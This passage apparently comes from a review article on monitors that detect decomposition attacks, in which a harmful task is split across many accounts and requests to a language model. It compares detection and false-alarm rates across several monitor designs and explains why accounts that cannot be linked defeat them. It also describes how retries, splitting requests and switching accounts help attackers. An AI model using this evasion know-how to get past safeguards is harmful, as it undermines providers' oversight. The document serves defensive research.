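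The researchers tested the monitor on reworded subquestions from DecomposedHarm. With Qwen3-8B as the judge, it flagged 52% of the harmful queries when it retrieved one earlier request and 74% when it retrieved five. About 91% of its flags were correct in both cases. With Qwen3-14B as the judge and five earlier requests, it flagged only 59% of the harmful queries, but 95% of its flags were correct.

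Better retrieval would improve detection only slightly. When the researchers gave the judge, Qwen3-8B, five random pieces of the correct task, it flagged only 77% of the harmful queries, so it often missed the harmful purpose even when it had the right pieces.

The 91% also depends on how many test queries were harmful. If half were, the false-alarm rate was about 7%. At that rate, if only one query in 10,000 were harmful, about one flag in 950 would be correct.

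In a separate test, the researchers hid the subquestions among 50,000 real chatbot requests. The closest match to a subquestion came from the same task 96% of the time. This fell to 77% when they added similar-sounding requests from other tasks. In the most difficult version, five retrieval models correctly matched 51–62% of harmful subquestions, compared with 88–96% of harmless ones. A provider would have to search far more than 50,000 requests, many of them about similar subjects.

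*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the judge to save time and uses two small models. One recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and reuses the earlier decision. The other places pieces of the same harmful task close together, and the system blocks a new request if it is close enough to an earlier one. On a dataset of 3.62 million requests, the system blocked at least one piece of more than 76% of attacks and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In a stricter test, it first blocked a request at the 2.65th piece on average, so an attacker would usually have one or two answers by then.

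The 0.2% is a rate per request, so it is hard to compare with a rate per user. If the errors were independent, someone who sends 400 harmless requests would have about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. In practice, the errors probably affect mostly people who work on sensitive subjects.

TwinGate handled more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, and 99% of requests took less than 0.3 seconds. One processor can store about six million requests, or an hour of traffic at full speed. Sun and colleagues found that merging similar records let the system work nearly as well with a quarter of the storage. In the same test, a monitor modelled on Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues' design had a false-alarm rate above 10% and handled less than a tenth of the traffic. The test was harsh for this monitor because the requests had no user or conversation labels, so its input mixed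 together requests from different users.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues kept the language-model judge but called it rarely. Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and adds it to a cluster of similar requests from any account. When a request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough moderately suspicious ones, the judge reads the most suspicious examples together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of traffic.

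One test used 50 hacking attacks, each split among separate agents and hidden in ordinary coding and web conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it.

| Ordinary conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Ordinary conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clusters | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.5% |
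| 100 | Clusters | 66% | 1.5% |

Memory adds roughly ten points at similar false-alarm rates. A false-alarm rate of 1.5% would still mean refusing about 400 of 27,200 ordinary conversations. The researchers also report that the monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. Part of that improvement comes from catching more attacks, because they counted each missed attack as caught at its last step.

### Users who cannot be linked

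All these monitors need some sign that requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* examines what a provider can do if an attacker's accounts have nothing visible in common. Its theory assumes the provider has the complete history of requests, unlimited computing power and, if it wants, a perfect list of what each answer would contribute to each protected task. The provider can also use account details, timing and network information to group requests. The provider's only limitation is that it can't observe who combines the answers afterwards.

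Suppose three accounts ask the party assistant about the bill, the hall and the flight. The accounts could belong to three helpers, or all belong to the guest of honour. If the wording, timing and account details are the same in both cases, any rule the assistant applies will have the same result, so it will either give the guest of honour the date or refuse a helper. Checking the replies or the model's activations doesn't help, because these are also the same in both cases.

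This is why, in the theorem described earlier, stopping every attack requires refusing 17.5% of the honest requests for the same pieces. The theorem assumes that the attacker gets only one attempt at each piece, fixes its requests in advance, and sends requests that look no different from honest requests for the same pieces. Under these assumptions, the provider can reduce the attacker's success rate only by refusing honest users.

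The provider can stop attacks while blocking far fewer honest requests if honest users are recognisable. If all the honest requests for a piece come from one familiar account and the attacker's comes from a new one, the provider can block first requests from new accounts. This stops every attack and blocks only 0.8% of the honest requests.

Retries weaken this defence. If the provider may refuse at most 1% of honest requests, the attacker's success rate rises from zero with one attempt to 37% with two and 92% with 16. Much of that rise comes from counting each failed attempt separately, so an honest user who fails 16 times counts as 16 refusals. The paper also gives a version of the calculation that counts each honest job once, and only if it never gets through. In that version, retries don't change the attacker's success rate. The 92% figure is therefore too high for a provider that cares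 mainly about whether honest users eventually get their work done.

Retries can also help because an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed if every attempt has some chance of getting through and earlier failures don't affect later attempts. At a 30% chance per attempt, five attempts give an 83% chance of getting a piece. The provider can prevent this only by always refusing at least one necessary piece, even when honest users ask for it.

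The paper also tested ten policies, including one with no defence, against two limits: refusing at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests. No policy that stayed within both limits stopped more than 3% of attacks in the main test. The table includes adapted versions of three monitors described above, followed by two reference cases with information that a real provider wouldn't have.

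| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Honest requests for the same pieces refused |
|---|---|---|
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% |
| Running summary of earlier requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of what each request provides | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

TwinGate blocked nothing at a threshold that met both limits, which is striking because two of its developers took part in this study. The earlier test included plenty of harmless traffic, but the new one deliberately added honest requests for the same pieces of code that the attacker needed. The tasks also differed from those used to develop TwinGate, so unfamiliar material may explain some of the drop in performance.

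This test may be harder than real conditions because of how the researchers chose its tasks. They started with 262 usable tasks and kept only the 91 for which they could produce at least ten honest requests for every piece. This rule may have removed many tasks that are easy to protect because one of their pieces has few honest uses. Models wrote the honest requests, so the requests don't show how often real users want the same things.

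### Raising the attacker's costs

The theorem applies only where a provider can't link an attacker's accounts and new accounts cost nothing. Reliable identity checks, payment details, account reputation and limits on how much a new account can do all weaken those conditions. The provider can also restrict what users do with an answer, for example by letting only authorised customers run certain tools.

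Imperfect detection is more useful when new accounts are hard to open. Suppose an attack needs five pieces and the attacker opens a new account for each attempt. If a monitor blocks half of the attempts, the attacker needs about ten accounts on average. If it blocks 90%, they need about 50. The extra 40 accounts are a minor obstacle if each takes a minute to open, but a major one if each needs a different bank card.

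Brown and colleagues suggest that AI providers could borrow from the rules that make banks verify their customers. They add that repeatedly opening and switching accounts may itself attract attention. Not every offender keeps switching accounts. Anthropic stopped the espionage campaign described earlier partly by finding and banning the accounts involved.

Failed attempts can also help a monitor catch later ones. When six testers spent two months attacking Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor, it caught ordinary jailbreaks as well as split tasks, because the testers reused similar prompts across accounts. TwinGate reduced the success rate of CKA-Agent, an attack that chooses each subquestion after reading earlier answers, from about 99% to 9%, partly because each blocked attempt gave it another example to match against later requests. When attackers tried to make their requests harder to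 connect, their success rate rose to at most 18% in tests by TwinGate's developers.

But in the later study with matched honest requests, a single retry often defeated a monitor that had worked at first. Whether retries help the attacker or the monitor seems to depend on how many honest users ask for the same things, because the monitor can act less readily on a match when there are more of them.

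Some of these burdens also fall on honest users. A newcomer without a bank card may be unable to open an account, and a researcher with a new account may have to wait for access that a regular customer already has. Monitors that search across accounts also require the provider to keep a searchable history of what people ask, including questions about their health, work and families.
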